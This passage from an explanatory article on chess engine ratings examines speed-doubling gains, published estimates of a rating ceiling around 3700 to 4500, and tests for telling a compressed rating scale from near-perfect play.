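The developers' own figures suggest a larger gain. They say Stockfish 17 can analyse games at least six times faster (2.6 doublings) than Stockfish 14 with roughly the same quality. They claimed up to 50 points for Stockfish 16 over 15 and up to 46 for 17 over 16. Together these gains come to up to 96 points, or about 37 per doubling. Leaving out the gain from version 14 to 15 makes this figure too low, but a speedup of more than six times would make it too high.

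So the benefit of extra speed may be "almost zero" in long games from balanced openings, but that estimate is too low in general. Data from long games are becoming scarcer. By September 2025, Schüle's list of CEGT's tables marked the two with the longest time limits as stopped.

Kominek's tests with doubled node counts show that the newest engines can still use extra computing power. The largest gain from a doubling was 100 rating points for Stockfish 1.31, 229 for Stockfish 11 and 319 for Stockfish 16, which made that gain at very low node counts. The ratings of newer versions rise more steeply at low speeds, so they level off sooner.

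### Estimates of a ceiling

If perfect play leads to a draw, no engine can keep winning against an opponent that plays almost perfectly, so ratings must level off. Nobody has proved that chess is a draw, although the results of top engines are strong evidence that it is.

The argument holds even if perfect play does not always lead to a draw. If some starting position were a forced win for White, two perfect players who played it once from each side would win one game each and finish level. A perfect player's rating is therefore a finite distance above that of any opponent that sometimes finishes level with it.

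A perfect player's rating lead over today's best engine would depend on the engine's mistakes. If the perfect player won 10% of games from balanced openings and drew the rest, it would be only 35 points ahead. But many positions offer several moves that keep the draw, and a perfect player that chose the most difficult one for its opponent would win more often than one that chose at random. Perfect play may therefore not correspond to a single rating.

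Little evidence supports the published estimates. *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (Friedel, August 2026) put the limit at around 4000. Friedel, a co-founder of ChessBase, argued that an engine of that strength could steer any game to at least a draw, but he did not derive the number from game results. Much of his article is a conversation with ChatGPT. He asked it to draw a rating curve that levels off at 4000, then presented the result as approximately the answer he was seeking. The curve is not evidence for that limit, because he specified 4000 in his request.

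A reader who commented as jbuczyna had a more definite method. Around 2010 he extrapolated the rise in draws with longer time limits and higher ratings, and estimated a ceiling of about 3800. He now thinks 3700 might be slightly closer. This method at least uses game results, but he gave neither the data nor the curve he fitted. The estimate also depends on the openings, and would have been higher if the engines had started from unbalanced positions.

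Other estimates are higher. Graham Laight, who posts on TalkChess as towforce, suggested a limit of 4200 in December 2024 after looking at charts of draws against ratings. By November 2025 he had raised his estimate to 4500.

Kominek's figures have the best support, because he measured performance curves for five versions of Stockfish. He saw a limit very close to 4000 for games started from Chess324 positions, on a scale matched to CCRL's main list. He thought 4500 might be reasonable with Pohl's unbalanced openings, and expected a lower limit on CCRL's own list, which uses balanced ones. His estimates for the same engines differ by 500 points or more, depending only on the starting positions.

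Each rating list sets its own level, so a rating above one of these limits doesn't disprove it. Reckless already has 4101 on CCRL's Fischer random list, but this doesn't show that Friedel was wrong about ordinary chess. For the same reason, the dates when the old trend would reach the limits mean little. The SSDF trend line passed 3700 at the end of 2022 and 3800 at the end of 2024, and would reach 4000 at the end of 2028 and 4500 in late 2038. SSDF's actual leader was rated only 3586 at the end of 2023.

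### A flat scale or a limit to skill

Ratings could be rising more slowly because the scale no longer registers better play, or because the engines already play almost perfectly. Either explanation would account for many draws and small rating gaps on an ordinary list. Having two engines play the same difficult openings from both sides could help distinguish between them.

If both engines were nearly perfect, the opening would decide the result. Playing White, each engine would win from the winning openings and draw from the others, so their records would be almost identical. Pohl's results allow this comparison, since Black hardly ever won. In the 3,000 games between Stockfish 19 and Stockfish 18, the newer version won about 43% of its games with White and the older one about 27%. When Stockfish 19 played Stockfish 16, the figures were 68% and 15%.

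Stockfish 18 still made many mistakes that Stockfish 19 did not, in games where each side examined about 14 million positions per move. At least some of the slowdown on ordinary rating lists must therefore come from the rating scale. But these results concern positions near the line between a win and a draw, and an engine could misjudge those often while almost never losing from the normal starting position.

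A direct test of the limit would repeat Pohl's matches with two copies of the same engine, one with twice as much time, and keep doubling both time limits. It would measure the share of game pairs that don't end level. If that share falls towards zero as the time grows, even from the hardest openings, extra search has stopped improving the moves. If it stays well above zero while the gap between the two copies disappears in games from balanced openings, the engine is still improving but the ordinary rating scale doesn't measure it.

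Counting mistakes would give a measure that doesn't depend on an opponent. Kominek estimated that most games end in draws once engines make about one mistake in every 1,000 moves. Games in the TCEC league lasted 75 moves a side on average, so at that rate about 86% of games would contain no mistakes. Testers can count mistakes exactly in positions with up to seven pieces, because complete tables show whether each move keeps a win or a draw. With more pieces, they have to rely on a stronger engine's evaluation, which may be wrong.
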